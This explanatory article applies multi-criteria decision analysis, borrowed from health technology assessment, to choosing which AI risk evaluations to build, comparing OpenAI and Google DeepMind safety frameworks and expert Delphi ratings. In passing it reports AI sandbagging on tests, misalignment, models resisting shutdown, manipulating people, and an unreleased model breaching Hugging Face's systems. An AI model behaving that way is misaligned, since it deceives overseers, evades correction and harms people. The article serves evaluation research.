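# Using multi-criteria decision analysis to choose which emerging AI risks to evaluate first

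## The decision evaluators face and how the method works

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for comparing options explicitly on several criteria, often by scoring each option on each criterion, weighting the criteria and adding up the results. Public bodies and companies have long used it for decisions about transport, energy, defence and the environment. Health care adopted it later, and some agencies that decide which treatments a health system should pay for now use it. People who test AI models for dangerous or harmful behaviour face a similar problem, because they could test for many harms but can build only a few new tests at a time.

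### Evaluations, and why nobody can build them all

An AI evaluation tests or studies what an AI model can do, or tends to do, to inform a decision, such as whether a company should release a model or a regulator should demand more safeguards. The simplest kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of marking the answers. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares a benchmark to an exam taken in class. Other evaluations study the real-world effects of access to a model, such as whether an attacker can get round its safeguards and how much harm that attacker could then do.

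Evaluation differs from risk assessment, although people often conflate the two. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes risk assessment as identifying possible harms in advance, with their severity and likelihood, and evaluation as testing whether failures actually occur, how often and under what conditions. A ranking of risks therefore doesn't settle which evaluations to do first, because a severe risk may already have a good test, or nobody may know how to test for it.

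*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes what building an evaluation involves. Developers have to set out how a harm could come about, turn that account into questions a test can answer, compile the tasks, find ways to draw out the model's full ability and decide how to grade the results. Testing whether a model would help a biology novice engineer a pathogen may require biology specialists, classified data and repeated attempts to break the model's safeguards, and few organisations can provide all of these.

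Evaluators who have chosen a single narrow risk must still decide how to test for it. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) compare three ways of testing whether a model could help someone find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap to run, but it points the model towards the flawed code, so a failure is much more informative than a success. BountyBench comes closer to the conditions in which security experts work, but it requires setting up and coordinating several systems. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most. The comparison grew out of workshops that the European Commission's AI Office held on how much testing a regulator may fairly demand. Mougan and colleagues conclude that there is not yet a settled method for weighing the information an evaluation yields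 against its burden.

Evaluations also become less useful over time. New benchmarks appear regularly, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), models then improve on them, developers game them, and they saturate, meaning the leading models all score near the top. A saturated test no longer distinguishes these models from one another. An evaluator who keeps running every old test therefore spends resources on increasingly uninformative results and has fewer left for new tests.

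The case for new tests is strongest for emerging risks, which are possible harms from AI that are new or growing and for which data and established tests are scarce. Evaluators therefore know least about the risks that most need a new test when they choose which to evaluate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) contrast familiar harms such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy with emerging ones such as overreliance on AI, the misuse of dangerous capabilities in weapons or cyberattacks, and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. They start from a catalogue of 1,725 documented risks, most of which fit into 24 groups.

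### How health agencies choose

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the formal appraisal of drugs, devices, tests and programmes to decide which a health system should pay for. HTA bodies include the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence in England and Wales and the Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee in Australia. They may support payment, reject it, or support it on condition that someone gathers more evidence. They commonly look at how well a treatment works, how severe the disease is and how badly patients need an alternative. These considerations have no natural common unit of measurement, and a treatment that does well on one may do poorly on another.

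Appraisal takes time and staff, so agencies also have to decide what to appraise. This earlier choice is the better parallel for AI evaluators. *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis for Health Care Decision Making* (Thokala, Devlin and colleagues, 2016) describes how the office that runs Thailand's universal coverage scheme worked with two research institutes in 2009 and 2010 to decide which treatments to add to its package. A consultation panel gathered 17 nominations from a wide range of interested groups. The project then compared them on five criteria: the number of people with the disease, the effectiveness of the treatment, variation in medical practice, the economic impact on households, and equity and social implications. After discussion, nine went forward to a full study of value for money and effect on the budget, and the decision makers then chose what to include. The Italian region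 of Lombardy has screened requests in a similar way since 2011, using a "quick and dirty" first look to decide which technologies get a full assessment.

The Thai project concluded that MCDA could contribute to rational, transparent and fair priority-setting. This finding concerns the process and doesn't establish whether the nine were the right choices. A health agency can usually find figures for how many people have a disease, but evaluators of an emerging AI risk often have no comparable count, which makes the method harder to transfer directly. The case for applying it to AI is an argument from analogy, with no record of results to support it yet.

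### The eight steps

Health researchers most often start from the account of MCDA by Thokala and colleagues, who wrote as a task force of ISPOR, an international society for health economics and outcomes research. The task force defined MCDA broadly, including methods that only lay out the evidence criterion by criterion to help people discuss it, whereas some textbooks reserve the name for methods that produce a single overall score. For methods that produce an overall score, the task force set out eight steps, which are listed here with what each would require of an AI evaluator.

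1. Define the decision. The team settles what the options are, who decides, whose preferences count and what kind of answer it needs. "Which evaluation should we build this year?" is a workable question. "Which AI risk is worst?" is a different one, and its answer may not help.
2. Choose the criteria. A criterion is a single respect in which the team compares the options, such as the severity of the harm. For the usual way of adding up, the set should be complete and free of overlap, and how much one criterion matters should not depend on how an option does on the others, a condition known as preferential independence.
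3. Measure performance. The team gathers evidence on how each option does on each criterion, from published studies where they exist and from expert opinion where they do not, and puts it in a table called a performance matrix.
4. Score the options. A score turns performance, which may come in deaths, dollars or months, into a number on a common scale, usually from 0 to 100.
5. Weight the criteria. A weight expresses how much a move from the worst to the best level of one criterion counts against such moves on the others.
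6. Aggregate. The team combines scores and weights into a total for each option.
7. Examine the uncertainty. In a sensitivity analysis, the team recalculates the result with changed weights, scores or criteria to see whether the ranking holds.
8. Report and interpret. The decision makers see the totals together with the uncertainties, and decide.

A team need not take the steps in order, and it often has to go back, for example when an argument over weights turns out to be about what a criterion means. It can also stop after the third step and discuss the table. In medicine, MCDA is established in some agencies but marginal in others. *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment* (Suzumura, Bortoluzzi and colleagues, 2026) repeats the same eight steps a decade later, but adds that MCDA is still uncommon in decisions about what Brazil's public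 health system should cover.

Newcomers most easily go wrong when scoring, because a score records how much people value a level of performance, rather than measuring the performance itself. Equal steps along the scale should therefore be worth the same to them. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, illustrates this with a fictional emergency call centre. Raising its capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10, because by then the centre can already handle most of its calls. An evaluator scoring severity must similarly decide whether the step from a thousand deaths to ten thousand is worth as many points as the step from ten thousand to a hundred thousand, which is a question that data can't settle.

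Weights make scores on different criteria comparable. Thokala and colleagues compare them to exchange rates. Just as people must convert euros, dollars and pounds to one currency before adding them, evaluators must weight 10 points of severity and 10 points of likelihood before combining them into one total.

### The additive formula

The usual way to combine the numbers is the additive model, which multiplies each score by its weight and sums the results:

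V(a) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

Here *a* is an option, meaning an evaluation that a team could build. There are *n* criteria, numbered *i* = 1 to *n*. The term vᵢ(a) is the score of option *a* on criterion *i*, from 0 to 100, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion, between 0 and 1. The sign Σ means "add up over all the criteria". V(a) is the total value of the option, which also lies between 0 and 100 because the weights sum to 1.

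The formula lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, to any extent the weights allow. Because its zero point is set by convention, only differences between totals are meaningful, so an option with 60 points is not twice as good as one with 30.

Small differences in total score can also be unreliable. Thokala and colleagues give an abstract example with three criteria in which one alternative beats another by 58.25 to 55.55. If a second source puts the losing alternative at 6 units instead of 6.5 on one criterion, where lower is better, its total rises to 59.75 and the order reverses.

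Outranking and reference-level methods are alternatives to the additive model. Outranking methods compare options two at a time on each criterion and combine the comparisons into a measure of how well the evidence supports ranking each option first. Reference-level methods look for the option that comes closest to the minimum performance levels that decision makers set in advance for each criterion. Health researchers use both far less than the additive model.

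### What people have tried for AI

No published work appears to have applied all eight steps to a list of possible AI evaluations. Several groups have used parts of the method or applied it to related questions.

The most direct attempt is a forum post, *Which AI Safety Benchmark Do We Need Most in 2025?*. It scores the need for a benchmark on each of more than 30 risks by multiplying three numbers: the probability of a typical bad case, its severity, and how far existing benchmarks fall short of full coverage on a scale of 0 to 10. In the published part of the table, the highest score, 225, goes to "mute news", the post's term for feeds that show people only views like their own. Weapons of mass destruction score 45 because the post rates existing benchmarks 8 out of 10 for coverage there. The post acknowledges that its judgements are subjective. A more serious problem is that the score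 does not account for whether anyone could build the test or would act on its result. Concentration of power ranks second with 130, although the same table marks it "unassessable" and the proposed measure is an index of how many companies make the best models, which is not a test of any model.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, did ask about feasibility. Their 53 experts rated areas of technical AI safety and security research, from a list of 105, on a scale of 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability. Tractability meant whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The survey team then multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise". Six of the ten most promising areas concern better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which gives some support for spending on evaluations but much less help in choosing among them. Evaluations for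 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks rank second, with 20.22 out of 25, but only three people rated that area, and only four rated the cyber evaluations a few places below. The team also fixed the relative weight of importance and tractability by multiplying the averages, without asking anyone what that weight should be.

Other work is less directly about choosing what to evaluate first. Saeri and colleagues had 272 experts rank risks, not evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses weighted scoring to grade AI companies' safety policies. Within its section on risk modelling, for example, a precisely defined method counts for 70% and the use of findings from adversarial testing for 15%. Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) applied five versions of full MCDA, but to a hospital's choice among ten AI diagnostic tools in simulated scenarios. Thurnherr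 and colleagues offer nine criteria, including urgency and development cost, for deciding who should build an evaluation once someone has decided it is needed.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers mostly use their safety frameworks to judge whether each risk is acceptable on its own. The frameworks often omit how to combine different kinds of risk, or leave it implicit. This can be enough for deciding whether to release a model, since a single unacceptable risk may stop the release. But a team with the budget for only one new test has to compare different kinds of risk, whether or not it does so explicitly.

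### A worked example

There is no published case to draw on, so this example is invented. Suppose a small team has four proposals for evaluations but can build only one in the coming year. One would test how much a model helps with cyberattacks, another whether it can manipulate people, and a third whether it makes its users emotionally dependent on it. The fourth is a multiple-choice quiz on the biology behind biological weapons, which every leading model already passes.

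The team picks four criteria: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, the chance that the evaluation's result would change a decision, and the chance that the team can build a valid test within a year. It gives severity a weight of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2. All the numbers here, including the weights, are made up. A real team would have to get its weights by questioning the people whose preferences count.

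| Evaluation | Severity (0.4) | Likelihood (0.2) | Would change a decision (0.2) | Valid test within a year (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack assistance | 80 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 68 |
| Manipulation | 60 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Emotional dependence | 40 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 66 |
| Biology quiz | 100 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 72 |

For cyberattack assistance, the formula gives 0.4 × 80 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 + 16 + 8 + 12 = 68. For the quiz, it gives 40 + 12 + 0 + 20 = 72.

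Each of the quiz's scores is easy to defend. A biological attack could be the worst harm on the list, so the quiz scores 100 for severity. Writing a quiz is easy, so it also scores 100 for the chance of being ready within a year. The team correctly recorded that the result would change nothing, since everybody already knows the models will pass. The arithmetic is also correct, but the quiz ranks first, four points ahead of the cyberattack evaluation, and the team is about to spend its year on a test from which it will learn nothing.

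## Choosing the criteria

The biology quiz won in the worked example partly because the team chose a bad criterion. The team gave each proposal points for being ready within a year, whether or not anybody had a use for the result. Later steps can correct for this, but it is easier to catch while the team is still deciding what to score.

Health researchers have worked out the conditions a set of criteria should meet before anyone adds up the scores. AI developers have separately published criteria for deciding which risks deserve attention. The developers don't always agree. For example, OpenAI stopped tracking AI persuasion in April 2025, five months before Google DeepMind started.

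### What the health guidance asks for

The first list of criteria is usually too long. In the ISPOR task force's second report, *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis for Health Care Decision Making—Emerging Good Practices* (2016), Marsh, IJzerman and colleagues suggest collecting candidates from earlier decisions, studies of people's priorities and consultation, then cutting the list down. A team can generate candidates by breaking its objective into parts, which tends to give general criteria that suit repeated use. It can also look at how the options differ, which gives more specific criteria for a single decision. An institute that picks new evaluations every year would do better to start from its objective, while a team choosing among four proposals can start from the proposals.

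The final set of criteria should be complete, meaning it captures every factor relevant to the decision. The forum post's formula for benchmark need was incomplete because it left out feasibility.

The team should also leave out criteria on which its proposals don't differ. If all four needed the same access to an unreleased model, scoring "access needed" would take up people's time without changing the ranking. But Marsh and colleagues add that leaving out something decision makers obviously care about may discredit the analysis. If all four proposals concerned equally severe harms, it might still be wise to keep severity and show that it doesn't affect the ranking.

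Criteria overlap when they count the same thing more than once. Assessments of psoriatic arthritis treatments often give the share of patients who improve by 20% and the share who improve by 50%, so a patient who improves by 50% is counted twice. An evaluator who scored proposals on both staff cost and months of work would make much the same mistake. Criteria can be correlated without overlapping. The harms the public fears most may also tend to be the most severe, but a team can still score public concern and severity separately if it cares about each for its own sake.

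Preferential independence is harder to achieve. An extra daily dose bothers patients more if it is an injection than if it is a pill, so the importance of dosing frequency depends on how patients take the drug. Marsh and colleagues recommend merging criteria like these into one, with levels such as "pill twice a day" and "injection twice a week".

The worked example has this fault. Having a test ready within a year matters more if someone would act on the result. The team could merge the two criteria into one, the chance that the test produces a valid result within a year and that the result changes a decision. If the scores in the table are percentages, and the chance of changing a decision assumes a valid test, the merged score is the product of the two. Cyberattack assistance gets 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, or 24 points, manipulation gets 35, emotional dependence 64 and the quiz zero. If the merged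 criterion keeps the combined weight of 0.4, the quiz's total falls from 72 points to 52. Emotional dependence leads with 59.6, just ahead of cyberattack assistance with 57.6. A real team would have to ask people for the weight again, because they would be judging a different criterion.

Each criterion also needs a clear definition. Marsh and colleagues say criteria should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. "Dangerous in biology" is ambiguous, because two people could score the same proposal differently and both be right. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, gives a much more precise definition. A model crosses the lower of the policy's two biological and chemical thresholds if it helps a novice with basic technical training create a known threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 would.

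A comprehensive criterion covers the full range of possible outcomes. If a severity scale stopped at a thousand deaths, an attack that killed a thousand people and a pandemic that killed a million would both get the top score of 100.

A direct criterion measures the outcome people care about, not a proxy for it. In medicine, for example, lowering blood pressure is a means of preventing strokes, so the direct criterion would be strokes prevented. Marsh and colleagues suggest repeatedly asking "Why do you care about that?" to get from the means to the aim. If a team proposed scoring how well models answer biology questions, repeating that question would lead them to the number of people a biological attack might kill.

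A criterion is operational if the information it requires is available and people can make trade-offs with it. This is the hardest property to achieve for emerging risks. Likelihood is an obvious criterion, but a team may have only experts' guesses about how likely a harm is if nobody has observed it yet. Absolute figures help where they exist, since "doubles the risk of an attack" means little to someone who doesn't know the original risk.

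There is no rule for how many criteria to use. In a review that Marsh and colleagues cite, health applications used 8.2 criteria on average, with a range of 3 to 19. A longer list may be more complete, but scoring and weighting more criteria tires people and makes their answers less consistent.

Many published health studies don't report testing their criteria. *Multi-criteria decision analysis for health technology assessment* (Oliveira, Mataloto and Kanavos, 2019) reviewed 129 articles and found that defining and modelling criteria was among the five difficulties they reported most often. Of the 46 articles that used a model to evaluate treatments or other technologies, only 28% fully discussed completeness, redundancy and overlap. Only 30% fully discussed preferential independence and set out the structure of their model. Some teams may have checked these things without reporting it, but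 AI evaluators who borrow a list of criteria from a health study shouldn't assume that anyone has tested it.

### How AI developers pick risks

OpenAI has published an explicit list. It tracks a capability closely, testing for it at each major release, if the capability creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
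- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible scenario leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with so little skill using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can head it off.

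These criteria are pass-or-fail conditions, with no scores or weights. A risk that fails one stays off the list, however well it does on the others. Some faults that would matter in a weighted sum are therefore harmless here. For example, "plausible" and "severe" overlap because both require a believable route to severe harm, but a risk gains nothing from passing the same check twice.

The list also can't be used to rank the risks that pass. It doesn't measure how likely a harm is, only whether someone can describe how it would happen. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement all meet the five criteria, so an evaluator with the budget for one new test would still have to choose among them. Where OpenAI does rank risks, it uses severity. Within its biological and chemical category, it puts biological evaluations first because the potential harm is greater.

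Requiring risks to be measurable is a problem when they are emerging, because it excludes those that lack a good test. OpenAI handles this with its Research Categories, which cover capabilities that miss at least one of the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. For these, it develops scenarios and measurement methods. The categories include long-range autonomy, self-replication, sandbagging (behaving differently in a test than in real use), and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones and gives them priority, but says that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons without access to classified work. An outside evaluator could do something similar by keeping a separate budget for risks that it can't yet measure.

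OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using the existing version two weeks later to classify Astra, then a forthcoming model.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a looser process. The company considers a wide range of risks, drawing on its own catalogues, internal expertise and outside research, and picks the areas where significant or severe harm from future models seems most likely. Severity and likelihood are the only criteria evident in this description. The company then traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and works out the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause it, which gives it a threshold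 to test for. It has settled on four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined area for AI research and misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions.

The April 2026 version added a lower tier for harm that would be significant but not severe. The tier so far covers weapons and misalignment. OpenAI's five criteria have no equivalent, because its framework excludes any harm below the severity threshold.

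Law has also begun to shape these lists. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework's definition of severe harm includes risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. This threshold is far below the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's own policy, and it covers a risk that the company had removed from its list a year earlier.

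### Why the companies disagreed about persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion in its framework until the April 2025 revision. It then turned to handling persuasion through rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the revision as a whole and that some praised its clearer categories. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

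OpenAI's explanation is brief. It wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without naming the criterion they fail.

Speed of harm looks like an obvious criterion. A campaign to manipulate opinion may take months, and people can respond while it is going on, so the harm is neither instant nor clearly beyond remedy. Google DeepMind's framework accepts much of this, mentioning the "lower velocity" of manipulation harms and the possibility of social defences. The company treats these as reasons against very costly security for such models, but it keeps manipulation on its list of risks.

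The companies most likely disagree about severity, since speed alone can't explain the difference. Google DeepMind thinks manipulation could plausibly do severe harm, while OpenAI apparently thought it would not cause thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If OpenAI had considered persuasion severe but slow, or severe but too hard to measure well, it could have made it a Research Category. It did not, and the sentence that excludes persuasion refers to the framework's definition of severe harm.

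Severity is hard to define partly because it needs a unit. If an influence operation swings an election, the damage has no obvious equivalent in deaths or dollars. A severity criterion defined only in those units can leave out such a harm before anyone has considered how bad it is, so the criterion isn't comprehensive in the health guidance's sense.

OpenAI's 2026 document brought manipulation back with a lower severity threshold, which fits this reading. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI may have just listed what it thought the law required. OpenAI (2026) also says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and persuasion remains outside that framework.

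| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar for severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
| Effect of slow harm | Keeps a risk off the tracked list if a remedy is feasible | Counts against costly security | No stated condition |
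| Status of manipulation | Outside the framework | Included, as exploratory | Included, as exploratory |
| Preferred way to check for it | Investigations of misuse | Tests, including studies with human participants | Monitoring after release |

The last row matters most to someone choosing evaluations. OpenAI now accepts manipulation as a category of risk but argues that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing a model beforehand. Google DeepMind has built tests, including some with human participants, according to a representative cited in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In one design, described in Google DeepMind (2026), researchers record what participants think about a subject, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups in which a model steers them, explicitly or not. Afterwards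 they measure attitudes again and look for changes in behaviour. They study both how well manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily the model resorts to it (propensity).

OpenAI has a point, because an influence operation needs accounts, an audience and repetition as well as a persuasive model, and a laboratory study shows little about the first three. But monitoring finds manipulation only after people have been exposed to it, and only where the company can see what users do. A team could agree with Google DeepMind about severity and with OpenAI about testing, and would then score a manipulation evaluation high on the first criterion and low on the second.

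### What the public wanted tested

None of these criteria measures what worries the people who use AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an early attempt to find out. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, ranked statements about what they wanted done to make AI safe for the public. They saw two statements at a time and picked the one they preferred. The organisers contributed 92 of the 136 statements and participants contributed the other 44. The organisers had designed the exercise to find risks that needed evaluations, and OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond.

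Participants wrote all five top statements. In the winning one, a participant asked that people fully understand what AI models are and how they work, and called overreliance on something they don't understand "a huge concern". The organisers recommended that companies create evaluations for overreliance.

That recommendation is based on an ambiguous result, because the winning statement combines two demands and some voters may have cared mainly about understanding. Oversight, understanding and governance all ranked above every category of specific risk, of which misuse ranked highest. Much of what people asked for was regulation and accountability, which testing a model cannot provide.

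The results are also more than three years old, so they are more useful as a precedent than as a guide to current opinion, but they show how much can depend on who chooses the criteria. The public's top statement mentioned overreliance, but neither OpenAI's tracked and research categories nor Google DeepMind's four areas include it. Overreliance harms people gradually and rarely kills anyone, so a team that measures severity in deaths will rank it low even if the public would not. Public concern will count only if the team makes it a criterion or defines severity more broadly.

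### Criteria for the test itself

The developers' criteria mostly concern the risks themselves, and the main exception is OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable. Someone choosing which tests to build also needs to know whether good ones already exist, whether anyone would act on the results, and how long a test would stay informative.

Coverage is easiest to judge one stage at a time. For instance, OpenAI's biology evaluations test whether a model can supply critical and sensitive information at each of five stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release. Another set of questions about the same stages would probably add little, but a laboratory study of whether the model's help makes a practical difference could add much more. OpenAI lists such studies among the ways to check its automated tests.

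OpenAI points out that a model's failure on some evaluations can help show that it hasn't reached a threshold, but a pass doesn't prove that it has. Once models pass such a test, developers can no longer use it to rule out the threshold, and the result doesn't show how dangerous the models are. A risk can therefore have many tests and still need a new one, so the number of benchmarks is a poor measure of coverage.

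Whether anyone would act on a result is easiest to judge when the developer has said in advance how it will respond. If a model reaches OpenAI's critical cyber threshold, the company's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI applied the policy's categories to its model Astra in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it reported that after several days of internal tests, along with expert assessments, it could not rule out critical capabilities. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on hold. Another unreleased OpenAI model had also breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the tests were not the only cause. But a cyber evaluation with such consequences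 deserves a high score on this criterion.

The score should rarely be 100, because OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of their internal safety group, and the company treats test results as one part of a wider judgement. The score also depends on who runs the test. A developer can stop its own release, whereas a university team with the same result may only be able to publish it. For manipulation, OpenAI has no detailed risk tiers that a result could trigger, so an outside team would have to ask how the company would respond to a result.

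Tests can lose their value quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve all its environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard set-up and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted ARC Prize's figures for Astra. Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models.

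Time spent building the test shortens this period. If a team expects the leading models to settle the matter in *T* months and needs *B* months to build the test, the test will be informative for *T* − *B* months, or not at all if *B* is larger than *T*. If *T* is eight months, a test that takes three months to build will be useful for five months, and one that takes nine months will be out of date before it is ready. The gap between Astra's two scores also suggests caution in estimating *T*, because anyone watching only the standard set-up would have overestimated how long the test would stay informative.

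However, a safety evaluation does not need to stay hard forever. If scores on a cyberattack test rise from 1% to 79%, the model may cross a threshold along the way, and the test is meant to show this. The relevant period is how long it remains uncertain whether the model has crossed that threshold. Tests of what a model tends to do are different because training can lower their scores as well as raise them. These tests become uninformative if models start sandbagging, which can happen without any visible change in the scores.

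These three criteria overlap. Existing tests matter because, where they already cover a risk, another test would tell decision makers little they don't already know. Saturation matters for nearly the same reason. In both cases the result is unlikely to change a decision, so a team that scored all three criteria separately could penalise a proposal three times for one weakness. It would usually do better to treat coverage and useful life as evidence about a single criterion, the chance that the result changes a decision. Experts may still find it easier to estimate coverage and useful life first, since they can look up which tests exist and how fast scores have risen, but have to guess what a company will do.

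## Scoring risks by expert judgement

Once a team has chosen its criteria, it has to score each proposal on every criterion, such as how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. These scores can come from measured data, calculation or expert opinion. There is little data on emerging risks, so most scores usually come from expert opinion, and the way a team collects and combines those opinions can change the ranking.

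### Data, calculations and ratings

Measured data are the best source where they exist. For some kinds of crime, a team can find estimates of the yearly cost. If there is no direct figure, the team may be able to calculate one from its parts. Suppose 1,000 criminal groups attempt a certain attack each year, help from AI raises their success rate from 1% to 1.5%, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The extra loss is then 1,000 × 0.005 × $2 million, or $10 million a year. These inputs are invented, and real ones might be little better than guesses. But anyone who disagrees with the result can point to the input they think is wrong, which is much harder with a bare score of "4 out of 5".

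Experts can also judge a risk directly, either by estimating a quantity (deaths, dollars, a probability) or by giving a rating, typically from 1 to 5. Ratings are quicker, but they need anchors that describe what each level means, because otherwise one person's 4 may be another person's 2.

Saeri and colleagues wrote anchors for ten kinds of harm for their Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Three of the ten look like this, in shortened form:

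| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2, minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
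| 5, catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The researchers tested the scale on six people before the study and made one correction as a result. The catastrophic level originally began at a loss of $10 billion, but the yearly damage from some risks was already estimated to be higher than that, so they raised the threshold to $100 billion. A loss of $50 billion now falls between levels 4 and 5. The researchers decided against a sixth level because the added precision would not justify the extra burden on the experts.

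Anchors also contain value judgements. On this scale, election interference is as bad as injuries without deaths. A team that thinks a stolen election is much worse than that should change the anchor before it scores an evaluation for manipulation. Otherwise, the total based on the experts' ratings will include the anchor's value judgement without anyone noticing.

### Why ratings can't simply be averaged or multiplied

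Ratings of this kind are ordinal, meaning they rank outcomes without measuring how far apart they are. Averaging them treats every step on the scale as the same size.

Suppose risk A is certain to cause level 4 harm, while risk B has an even chance of causing level 3 or level 5 harm. Both have an average score of 4. If level 3 represents 50 deaths, level 4 represents 10,000 and level 5 represents 2 million, all of which fit the anchors, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths for A and about a million for B.

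Averaging experts' ratings can make the order of risks depend on which numbers the team chose as labels for the levels. If three experts rate risk C at 3, 3 and 3, and risk D at 1, 1 and 5, the averages are 3 and 2.33, so C comes first. If the team had called the top level 10 instead of 5, the levels would still be in the same order, but D's average would be 4 and D would come first. The median, or middle rating, avoids this problem, since it is the third level for C and the lowest level for D whatever the team calls them. But the median does not reflect how bad the third expert thought D could be, and with catastrophic risks that may be the opinion that matters most.

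Multiplying ratings requires an even stronger assumption, that a 4 is twice as much as a 2. A risk with severity 5 and likelihood 2 scores 10, while one with severity 3 and likelihood 4 scores 12, so the second ranks higher. But if each level on both scales stood for ten times the level below, the two risks would have the same expected harm. On scales like that, evaluators should add the ratings, which gives 7 for both risks.

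Multiplication is valid when the numbers are real quantities. For example, the chance of an attack times the deaths it would cause gives the expected deaths. Multiplying the two percentages in the worked example was sound for the same reason. However, O'Brien and colleagues' score for "promise" is the product of two average ratings, so it relies on both assumptions.

### The MIT-led Delphi study

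Saeri and colleagues partly avoided these problems by asking experts for probabilities, in a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published in June 2026. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and had either two years of relevant experience or at least three substantive publications on AI risk. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels, according to how likely they thought each level of harm was over the five years to September 2030.

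They did this once for each of two scenarios. The "business as usual" scenario assumed that organisations and governments would carry on as they were, without further measures specific to AI. The "pragmatic mitigations" scenario assumed cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The first round took place in September 2025. In the next two rounds, in October and November, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers, along with anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

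Because people rated only the risks in their own areas, the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. These were the five most severe risks under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
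| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

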